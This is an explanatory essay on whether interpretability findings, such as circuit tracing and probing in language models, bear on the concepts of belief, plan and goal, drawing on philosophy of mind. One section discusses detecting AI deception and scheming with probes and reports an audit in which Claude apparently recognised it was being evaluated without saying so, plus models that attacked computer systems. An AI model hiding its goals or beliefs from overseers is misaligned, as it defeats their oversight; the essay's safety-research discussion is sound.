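# Whether interpretability findings change what belief, plan and goal mean for AI systems

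## Beliefs, goals and the inside of a neural network

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted by a training process, rather than from rules that someone wrote out. People explain what these systems do much as they explain each other, by saying that a chatbot knows or assumes something, or is trying to help. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain them by their internal parts and how those parts causally affect one another. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether discoveries about a network's insides should change what it means to say that an AI system believes, plans or wants something.

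In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". In everyday terms, the model believes that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and it combines these beliefs because it wants to complete the sentence correctly.

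The other description begins with tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the system's input. The network uses these tokens to compute internal numbers called activations. Lindsey and colleagues identified features, which are patterns in the activations that track some property of the input or of the coming output. Features for Dallas raised the activity of features for Texas. The Texas features and features that respond to the word "capital" then raised the activity of features that make "Austin" the likely next word. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, after which the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

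The activity of the Texas features resembles a belief that Dallas is in Texas, since it comes between question and answer, and changing it changes the answer much as a change of belief would. But a feature for Texas represents a place, while a belief is about something being the case, such as Dallas being in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the answer did not depend only on the inference through Texas. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

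### The everyday vocabulary

Folk psychology is philosophers' term for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. "Folk" here means ordinary and doesn't imply that the practice is mistaken. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who believes this about Jay will predict that Jay will stay at home. People make such predictions all day with hardly any effort.

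These predictions rely on states called propositional attitudes. Each combines a proposition, such as "it is raining", with an attitude towards it, such as believing, hoping or fearing. If the sky is clear, someone who believes that it is raining is mistaken, while someone who wants it to rain is only disappointed. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Finding a proposition inside a machine is therefore not enough to find an attitude.

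Attitudes also differ in whether they are active at a given moment. A person may believe for decades that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain but rarely use that belief. Philosophers call the lasting state a standing belief, and call the belief occurrent when it is active. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common account on which an attitude is active when it causally influences behaviour or other mental states, whether or not its owner is conscious of it. That account presupposes that attitudes are causes, which is the dominant view today. An older view, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, held that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. Causal studies of neural networks bear directly on the causal view and much less on the older one.

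### Weights, activations and the path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units, or neurons. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The weights stay fixed after training. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input using those weights, so they change with each input.

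In this first stage, the network learns to assign a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what it does. Some sceptics conclude that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason or believe. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection also had a simple criterion, yet it produced organisms with complex abilities.

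Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, follow the words "Michael Jordan plays" through a transformer, and their simplified example introduces most of the parts. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers of two alternating kinds, attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

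new vector = old vector + what the layer computed.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. Since layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, later layers can still use what earlier ones added.

Attention layers move information from one position to another. The layer computes a query vector *q* for the current token, and a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ* for each available position *i*. The product *q·kᵢ* measures how well a position's key matches the query. The layer converts these scores into proportions *aᵢ* that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum Σ *aᵢvᵢ* to the current token's stream. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with a different query. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions,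 each carrying 128 numbers.

In the example, an attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer, which works within a single position, combines the two into a representation of the basketball player. It also adds associated information from its weights, including the sport. Another attention head carries that information to the position of "plays". The last step of the network converts the vector at that position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "basketball" has the highest probability.

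For facts learned in training, weights and activations roughly correspond to the two kinds of belief. The weights would hold the lasting belief that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and the activations would be that belief in use. The comparison fails for facts learned in conversation. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the model leaves walnuts out of a recipe twenty messages later, the information never entered the weights. It lasted only as long as the conversation, in the text and in the keys and values computed from it. Human psychology has no exact equivalent of this division between what the weights store and what the conversation holds.

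### Features, circuits and a dispute about parts

Early interpretability researchers hoped to read a network neuron by neuron, but they found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain for non-specialists in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The network can use these to represent far more than *n* features. The features interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable because few features are active at once. On this account, the unit to look for is a direction in activation space. Projecting an activation vector *x* onto a feature's direction *d* measures how strongly that feature is present.

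Researchers find these directions by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method with 30 million features. A circuit is a set of features or other components, along with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. One example is the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, which they traced in a substitute model built from the features. Because the substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, they then tested the circuit in Claude itself.

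Researchers now dispute whether interpretability needed learned features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire offers the working hypothesis that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern networks make sense individually. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons. Whether a belief is a distinct part of a network depends on what counts as a part, which the field has not settled.

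Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the thing in the world that the direction tracks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle.

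### What a probe shows and what an intervention adds

Millière and Buckner distinguish two conditions that an internal state must meet to count as representing anything. In their example, a researcher suspects that a model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular.

The first is that the state carries the information. To test this, the researcher collects activations from many sentences with known subjects and trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe does well on sentences that were not in its training data, the state contains the information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. The network may not use it at all, just as the sound of an engine carries information about its speed but doesn't help drive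 the car.

The second condition is that the network uses the information. Testing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or weights. If erasing the singular-plural information disrupts verb agreement but leaves other abilities intact, the network was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner report that experiments of this kind have given that result. Interventions can also strengthen a feature. In an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, and the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly can change the output, but the network never reaches that level of activation unaided, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal operation.

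Even a state that passes both tests may not be a representation in the full sense, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner therefore also want a theory of what the state has the function of tracking, usually drawn from the history of training that selected it. Such a theory allows a further check. Suppose the subject is singular, but the model produces a plural verb and the probe reads "plural". If changing the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the network had misrepresented the sentence. All this concerns grammatical number, and a state would have to meet further conditions to count as a belief.

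### Why a defect in the concept becomes a defect in the test

Safety researchers want to catch AI systems that deceive their users, and the terms for this misconduct are defined using belief and intention. Williams and colleagues give the standard definitions. Deceiving means intentionally causing someone to believe something false, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. Safety researchers usually use "scheming" to mean hiding one's real goals from one's overseers in order to pursue them later. A false statement alone proves none of these, since it could also come from a joke, fiction, role play or error.

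Williams and colleagues object to defining deception by its effects on users, without reference to the machine's internal states, because this gives up the reason for looking inside. The hope was to find mismatches between what a system asserts and what it believes, and researchers have trained probes to do this. If "belief" picks out nothing stable in a network, a probe has nothing to compare the assertion with. If it picks out two states, say one that governs answers to questions and another that governs tool use, a probe that reads only the first will miss a mismatch between what the system says and the state that guides its actions.

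Developers already rely on these words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They used the pair to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and reported cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Their evidence was decoded descriptions, corroborated by experiments using independent methods. Concluding from this evidence that Claude "believed" something requires a view of what belief is. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaving models, including models that attacked real computer systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" (Lindsey's quotation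 marks) when it acted.

### What a finding could contradict

A discovery about mechanism can conflict with an everyday concept only where the concept commits its users to something about how the system works. The question, put exactly, is therefore which commitments of the ordinary concepts of belief, plan and goal a finding about mechanism could contradict. How many such commitments there are is itself in dispute, since on some theories a system that behaves predictably enough as a believer is one. Six are plausible enough to test:

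1. A belief is a separate state. A person can give up the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas and keep nearly all the others, and the belief can be at work on one occasion and idle on the next. A network in which no fact could change or act without the rest would not fit this.
2. A believer takes the proposition to be true. Someone reading a novel represents a great deal that they do not believe, so a network of believed propositions needs some difference between representing a claim and accepting it.
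3. A belief guides action, and not only talk. A state that a probe can read but nothing downstream uses would fail here. So, less obviously, would one that shapes answers to quiz questions and has no effect on what the system does.
4. A belief belongs to someone. In the Dallas case the owner might be the model as a whole, the model as it runs in one conversation, or the character of a helpful assistant that it has taken on, and evidence about which of these keeps a consistent set of beliefs could tell for or against each.
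5. A plan settles something in advance. If a network does prepare later words while producing earlier ones, it remains to ask whether the preparation fixes the outcome or only makes some outcomes likelier.
6. A goal is a component that produces behaviour. "It wants to help" sounds like the name of an internal cause, but it may only summarise a pattern in what the system does, with no single part of the network answering to it.

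## How a finding about mechanism could change a concept of mind

A finding that contradicts one of these commitments does not change a concept by itself. Anyone who wants to revise or drop the concept needs an argument with three premises. For belief, and for some commitment P, it runs:

1. The concept of belief commits its users to P.
2. The findings show that P is false of the system.
3. P is essential to the concept, so a state that lacked it would not be a belief.

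If all three premises are true, the system has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. People would then have to stop saying that it believes things, or mean something new by "believes". But each premise could be false.

Sometimes a finding rules out a mechanism that the concept never required. In the 1980s the philosopher Patricia Churchland argued that the brain seems to contain nothing like the sentence structure that beliefs appear to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Daniel Dennett found it curious to try to refute folk psychology by refuting Jerry Fodor, the philosopher best known for holding that people think in an inner language. Someone can predict that Jay will avoid Sally's party without having an opinion about Fodor's theory.

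The findings may also not show that P is false. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks store no belief separately from the others, but they conceded that such a network might have a code that nobody had found. They considered a word processor, which can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Casual inspection would not reveal where the sentence was, yet an engineer who knew the system could erase it and leave the rest. They replied that their critics had to show that such a code was likely, not merely possible. Interpretability researchers now look for such codes, so their findings can support an everyday concept as well as undermine it.

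Or P may be false but inessential. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong to think that the planets circled the Earth, but their mistake didn't mean that planets don't exist.

Someone who learns that a language model lacks an essential feature of belief can also conclude that the model has no beliefs and keep the concept of belief as it is. Similarly, learning that whales have lungs is a reason to stop calling them fish but leaves the concept of a fish unchanged. People could not respond this way to a finding about human brains, because humans are the standard case of believers. Findings about AI give people reason to change the concept only if they cannot easily stop applying it to AI systems, for instance because they have no other workable way to predict what a model will do.

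### Four fates of a concept

The kinetic theory of heat had opposite effects on two older concepts. Physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules' motion. For a simple gas the relation is

½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ = (3/2)*kT*,

where *m* is the mass of one molecule, ⟨*v*²⟩ the average of the squared speeds, *T* the temperature and *k* a constant. Nearly everything that people already said about temperature stayed true and gained an explanation, so they retained the concept. Many earlier scientists had also believed in caloric, an elastic fluid that was supposed to flow from hot things to cold ones. Nothing in the kinetic theory resembled the fluid, and scientists eliminated it. A new theory can therefore be revolutionary without being fatal to every concept in its path.

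Astronomy shows how a concept can be revised. Ptolemy was wrong about the nature of the planets and the laws of their motion, but Ramsey and colleagues think it would be "something of a joke" to say that Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy's planets do not exist. Astronomers gave up some of his claims about planets but kept the concept, and extended it to include the Earth. Revising the concept of belief could similarly bring in systems that the old version left out.

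Studies of amnesia split the concept of memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over several days, though he did not remember having done the task before. Psychologists kept the concept of memory, but evidence of this kind led them to distinguish memory for facts and events from memory for skills. Whether Molaison could remember the task then depended on which kind of memory was meant. Similarly, if one state governed a model's answers and another its use of tools, the question of what the model believes would have no single answer.

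Some philosophers think scientists should drop a concept if it turns out to cover several different kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Griffiths's argument that "emotion" lumps together automatic reactions such as fear, more thoughtful states such as jealousy, and social constructions. Because different mechanisms produce them, Griffiths wants psychologists to use the narrower categories and drop the broad one. Critics reply that the same reasoning would require psychologists to give up the concepts of memory and inference, which they show no sign of doing. William Ramsey calls such proposals "kind dissolution" to distinguish them from elimination, because the states once grouped under one name all still exist.

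### Where revision ends and elimination begins

A better theory does not by itself show that the things in the old theory do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues use the philosopher Steven Savitt's distinction between ontologically conservative theory changes, which keep the old entities or identify them with new ones, and ontologically radical changes, which discard them. To tell which kind has occurred, they look for something in the new theory that could be the old entity. If everything in the new theory is "deeply and fundamentally different" from the old entity, they think it is reasonable to conclude that the old entity does not exist. They admit that no one has a measure of such difference and that the verdict is "a judgment call".

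The philosopher William Lycan would almost always keep the concept. He was willing to give up much of what common sense holds about belief and still conclude that beliefs exist and that people had been wrong about them. He thought the word "belief" refers to a natural kind that people only dimly understand and that psychology will one day describe properly. He expected it to be "some kind of information bearing inner state of a sentient being", with perhaps only a few of the properties that people now ascribe to beliefs.

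Ramsey and colleagues reply that by this standard phlogiston exists too. Chemists thought that burning things released phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen. A liberal enough historian could say that phlogiston was oxygen all along and that chemists had merely been very wrong about it. Ramsey and colleagues also reject the opposite extreme, which they associate with Paul Feyerabend and perhaps Thomas Kuhn, that even fairly small changes in a theory are reason to suspect that the entities it described do not exist. By that standard, changes in astronomy would have eliminated the planets.

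The phlogiston reply works against a concept that can survive the loss of any of its commitments. Lycan's defenders could answer that phlogiston's one role was to leave a burning object, whereas oxygen combines with it. A state that carried information and guided action would keep much more of the role of a belief. But to give this answer, Lycan's defenders must say which commitments matter most, and so take a position on what is essential to belief. Lycan's own formula also restricts belief to sentient beings, and a circuit diagram is unlikely to settle whether a system is sentient.

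Stephen Stich, who co-wrote the phlogiston reply, later came to doubt that this distinction exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his worry that no principled test separates words that refer to something badly misdescribed from words that refer to nothing. If so, neither eliminativists nor their opponents can win. The encyclopedia's answer is that people can recognise clear cases without a theory of reference, and hardly anyone thinks that "demon" refers to something. That leaves the middle cases undecided, and belief in language models may well be one. Two researchers could agree about every circuit in a model and still disagree about whether it has beliefs of an unexpected kind or none. They could still say which commitments of the concept failed, which is what a safety researcher using a probe needs to know.

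### Eliminativism as a prediction and as a method

Paul Churchland made the best-known case for elimination in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). The paper assumes that folk psychology is a theory that postulates beliefs and desires, and judges it like any other theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Churchland found that folk psychology was stagnant and did not cover dreaming, mental illness, learning or much of memory. He also argued that it is unlikely to be right, because folk physics, folk biology and folk accounts of disease all turned out to be badly wrong, and the mind is harder to understand than any of their subjects.

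Defenders of folk psychology answer that a theory can be incomplete without being false, that this one has inspired productive research, and that people use it to predict one another remarkably well. Churchland's side responds that false theories often look successful until a replacement arrives. Neither argument applies to AI unchanged. Folk psychology's record comes from humans and animals, so it may not work for a transformer. But language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about what people believe and want, so the old vocabulary may well predict some of their behaviour.

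Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, argues that readers have misunderstood the whole eliminativist tradition. Ramsey, who also wrote the encyclopedia's article, treats eliminativism as a claim about what does not exist. Tümkaya reads Quine, Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich as mainly advising how to revise, replace or retire psychological concepts when science challenges them. Conclusions about what exists come later and depend on what the science finds. On this reading, Churchland was predicting the outcome of future research, and the Churchlands themselves preferred the name "revisionary materialism". Tümkaya also counts Griffiths's proposal about emotion as an application of the method, while Ramsey classifies it differently.

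Under Ramsey's definition, researchers should eliminate "belief" for language models only after showing that nothing in the models comes close to being a belief. Under Tümkaya's, they could stop using the word in a monitoring system because it leads them to misread their probes, without deciding whether models have beliefs. The second decision needs much less evidence, and citing it as proof that models have no beliefs would be a mistake.

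### What each theory of belief counts as evidence

Whether a commitment is part of the concept of belief depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. Millière and Buckner trace many disputes about language models to older disagreements of this kind. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) order the main theories of belief by how much they require of a believer's internal workings.

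Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, a person believes that P if they are inclined to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Narrow dispositionalists count only dispositions to behave and to enter further mental states, while wide dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to have conscious experiences. For Schwitzgebel, a system that behaved and thought as a believer does but had no conscious experience would be a borderline believer.

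Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that would make its behaviour rational. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if assuming that it is rational predicts its behaviour well. To avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, he adds that this assumption must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Representationalists also require an internal state that represents the proposition believed or desired and has the right causal role.

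Functionalists define a belief by its role: what brings it about, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. David Lewis gave this view a precise form. Gather the platitudes of common-sense psychology into one long statement, and replace each mental term with a variable:

∃*x*₁ … ∃*xₙ* T(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*).

According to the formula, there are *n* states related to one another, and to perception and behaviour, in the ways the platitudes T describe. A belief is whatever state occupies the belief position. The state only has to fit that position approximately, so the dispute about what is essential becomes a dispute about how closely it must fit.

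| Theory | What believing something takes | What bears on it directly | What bears on it indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state with the right content and causal role | Probes and interventions that identify the state and its effects | Behaviour, as a clue to the state |
| Functionalism | A state of any make that fills the role of belief | Interventions that show how states affect one another and the output | Behaviour, as a clue to the role |
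| Narrow dispositionalism | The right dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states | Behaviour across many situations | Circuits that explain or predict the dispositions |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same, with dispositions to conscious experience | Behaviour, and any evidence about experience | Circuits, as above |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational believer | How well the interpretation predicts new behaviour | Circuits that reveal where prediction will fail |

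Researchers who accept different theories may also look for a desire in different places. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting a language model to a file of written memories. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and planned accordingly. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist would take this behavior as good evidence of a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's candidate for the desire itself is a sentence in the file, which an interpretability researcher who studied only the network's activations could easily miss.

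### Different machinery, same state

Functionalists usually accept multiple realizability, the thesis that systems with different physical make-ups can be in the same mental state, much as different computers can run the same program. If they are right, the fact that a transformer adds vectors to a residual stream and brains do not is no argument against the transformer having beliefs.

This protects the concept against differences in material and layout, but a system in which nothing filled the role would still have no beliefs. It also leaves open whether a description of a network competes with the everyday one. Ramsey and colleagues point out that a network model can be an account of how a psychological process is implemented, in which case both descriptions can be true. It can also be a rival psychological theory, in which case at most one of them is right. The description of the path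 from Dallas through Texas to Austin is most naturally read as an account of how the model carries out an inference, which is compatible with the everyday description.

Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" (1991) goes further and allows a belief to be real even if no single part of the system is that belief. Its main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. These rules produce the glider, a pattern of five cells that reappears one square away diagonally every four steps. The rules don't mention gliders, but someone who knows about them can predict the grid with far less work than computing every cell would take, though they will occasionally be wrong when a glider hits something.

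Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more compact than listing it bit by bit. He counts beliefs as patterns of this kind in people's behaviour, which could be predicted without them only by an enormous calculation. On this view, a model can have beliefs even if its circuit diagram contains none, just as gliders are real patterns in Conway's Game of Life even though its rules don't mention them. Interpretability findings could still count against a model's having beliefs, though indirectly. If they showed that its sensible answers came from separate tricks that break down on unfamiliar questions, the compact description would no longer predict its behaviour, and an interpretationist would have to stop attributing beliefs to it.

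### The case that mechanism is the wrong level

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, and that one can know this without examining its internal workings. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critical study of arguments against attributing minds to language models, describes their book as a broad defence of such attributions that remains neutral on consciousness. Cappelen and Dever start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then reason from ordinary connections between mental states: a system that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and it believes what it knows. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.

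They insist that they are arguing from evidence and are not functionalists. A witness who sees Jones standing over a corpse with a knife can reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, although an innocent person could also be holding a knife. In the same way, correct answers are strong evidence of knowledge, even if we can imagine a machine that gives them without knowing anything.

Cappelen and Dever argue that interpretability results are neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing a mental state. To show that such results are not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains the full rules of grammar in one module but who normally talks using quick shortcuts, which the module only occasionally checks and corrects. The speaker is following the rules of grammar, yet a scientist who recorded the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts. The corrections could even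 come from other people. So failing to find logical steps inside a network does not show that the network did not reason.

Cappelen and Dever's argument against sufficiency concerns a method in which researchers generate the image that most strongly activates a neuron. Suppose the image looks like a dog's snout, and the researchers conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers called a snout, and that something about the network itself has to make the neuron about snouts.

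That objection is sound against labelling by eye. It has less force against Millière and Buckner's fuller set of tests, which check whether the network uses the information and what training selected the state to track. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that interpretability data, with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought. Evidence can also be strong without being necessary or sufficient for what it supports, as Jones's knife can be in a murder case.

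Their starting point also has a weakness that inner evidence could help with. They estimate that people are right well over 99 per cent of the time about whether something has a mind. But they acknowledge in a note that if people detect minds through some other feature that usually accompanies them, people may not be as reliable about things that have that feature but no mind. Fluent conversation is an obvious candidate, and language models are trained to produce it.

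Friedman and Duede (2026) make a more moderate case in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticize the common practice of listing the typical features of belief, finding an internal state that has them, and concluding that the state is a belief. They object that a state can have those features without being a belief. For example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, but it shifts with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede doubt that present probes can tell the two apart, because doing so requires observing how a system behaves as the stakes and the evidence change.

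They draw on a dispute in neuroscience. "Neuroscience Needs Behavior" (2017), by John Krakauer and colleagues, criticised the hope that ever finer measurements of neural circuits would explain behaviour on their own, since nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. A closer parallel comes from weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals resemble messages from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

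For language models, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the natural environment. They propose varying the training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They expect interpretability to contribute to the account, but not to be the largest part of it. They say they differ from Cappelen and Dever on this point.

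### The case for inner evidence

In "Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability" (2024), Alex Grzankowski argues that how a system produces its answers matters to whether it is intelligent. The paper replies to Microsoft researchers who had judged GPT-4's intelligence by testing what it could do. The philosopher Ned Block had given a famous argument for the view Grzankowski defends. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but most people would not say that it thinks. No real computer could hold such a table, but one could rely on a smaller mixture of memory and shortcuts, which a limited set of tests may not expose.

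Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident about representation. Largely on interpretability evidence, they argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for it: internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and were produced by a selective process such as training. In one of their main examples, Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

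Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of action open. Coding agents that break a task into parts, test their work and change course when something fails look very much like systems with beliefs and intentions. But users set their goals, and small changes in wording can change what a model does, which makes it harder to see the model as pursuing one stable aim. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. It is a problem for representationalists as well as interpretationists, because a representation that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not have the role of a belief.

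They nevertheless think representationalists have the easier task, since "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" and can keep learning what the representations do. The access is perfect only in that researchers can read every number. They still have to work out what the numbers do, and circuit tracing often fails at that.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) proposes a framework that combines several levels of explanation, and Friedman and Duede's example shows why that might be useful. To tell belief from acceptance, a researcher could raise the stakes of a question while holding the evidence fixed. If the model's answer changed, the researcher could not tell from behaviour alone whether the model had stopped treating the claim as true or had only become more cautious about asserting it. A probe that had passed the earlier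 tests could help to decide, provided the network has a state specific to that claim that a researcher can find and track across situations.

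## Whether a single belief is a separate part of the network

In everyday psychology, people assume that a believer has states specific to particular claims. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues argued that some neural networks have no such states, and that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs either. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, called this the most widely debated argument from neural networks to eliminativism.

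Ramsey and colleagues thought such networks violate what they called propositional modularity, the thesis that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaningful states that help to cause other mental states and behaviour. Beliefs are discrete if people can gain or lose them one at a time. Someone might, for example, wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are meaningful in that everyday generalisations depend on what they are about. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then hear of snow there, will usually expect the train to be late.

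An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal part. A butler tells Clouseau he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and either belief is enough to show that the butler is lying. In everyday psychology, we assume that there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used, and that he may have used only one even though he held both.

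### Networks A and B

To show how a network could lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues built one, Network A, that judges whether simple statements about animals are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each statement enters as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. A network of this type computes

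*hⱼ* = *s*(Σᵢ *wⱼᵢxᵢ* + *bⱼ*) and *y* = *s*(Σⱼ *vⱼhⱼ* + *c*),

where the *x* are the inputs, the *h* are the activations of the hidden units and *y* is the output. Training sets the weights *w* and *v* and the constants *b* and *c*, called biases. The function *s* turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Network A was trained on ten true statements, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training stopped when every true statement gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was among the 16.

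Network A stores everything it learned in 68 weights and five biases. Ramsey and colleagues contrast it with an older kind of computer model of memory, which gives each proposition its own node. A user of that model can delete "cats have paws" without changing the rest, or check whether a particular search reached it. In Network A, every answer depends on all four hidden units, and each weight helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition helped to cause a given answer. If a detective's mind were built this way, nobody could say whether his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train led him to conclude that the butler was lying.

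Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differ from Network A's throughout, and nobody can identify any one difference as the belief that fish have eggs. A third network trained on a few more or fewer statements would differ from both just as widely. All of these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no other shared feature that a theory of networks could describe. In everyday psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a group that we can generalise about.

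The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks trained separately usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same things. A better test would be to take the trained Network A and try to add the one fact about fish without changing anything else. Researchers later tried this with language models.

Critics doubted that such small networks had anything to do with minds. Some, including Dennett, thought that no network of this type could learn even a few thousand propositions. Others pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are after being told once, whereas Network A would need extensive retraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism (the study of minds as neural networks) reports the objection that a network whose signals run only from input to output is too weak to explain short-term memory.

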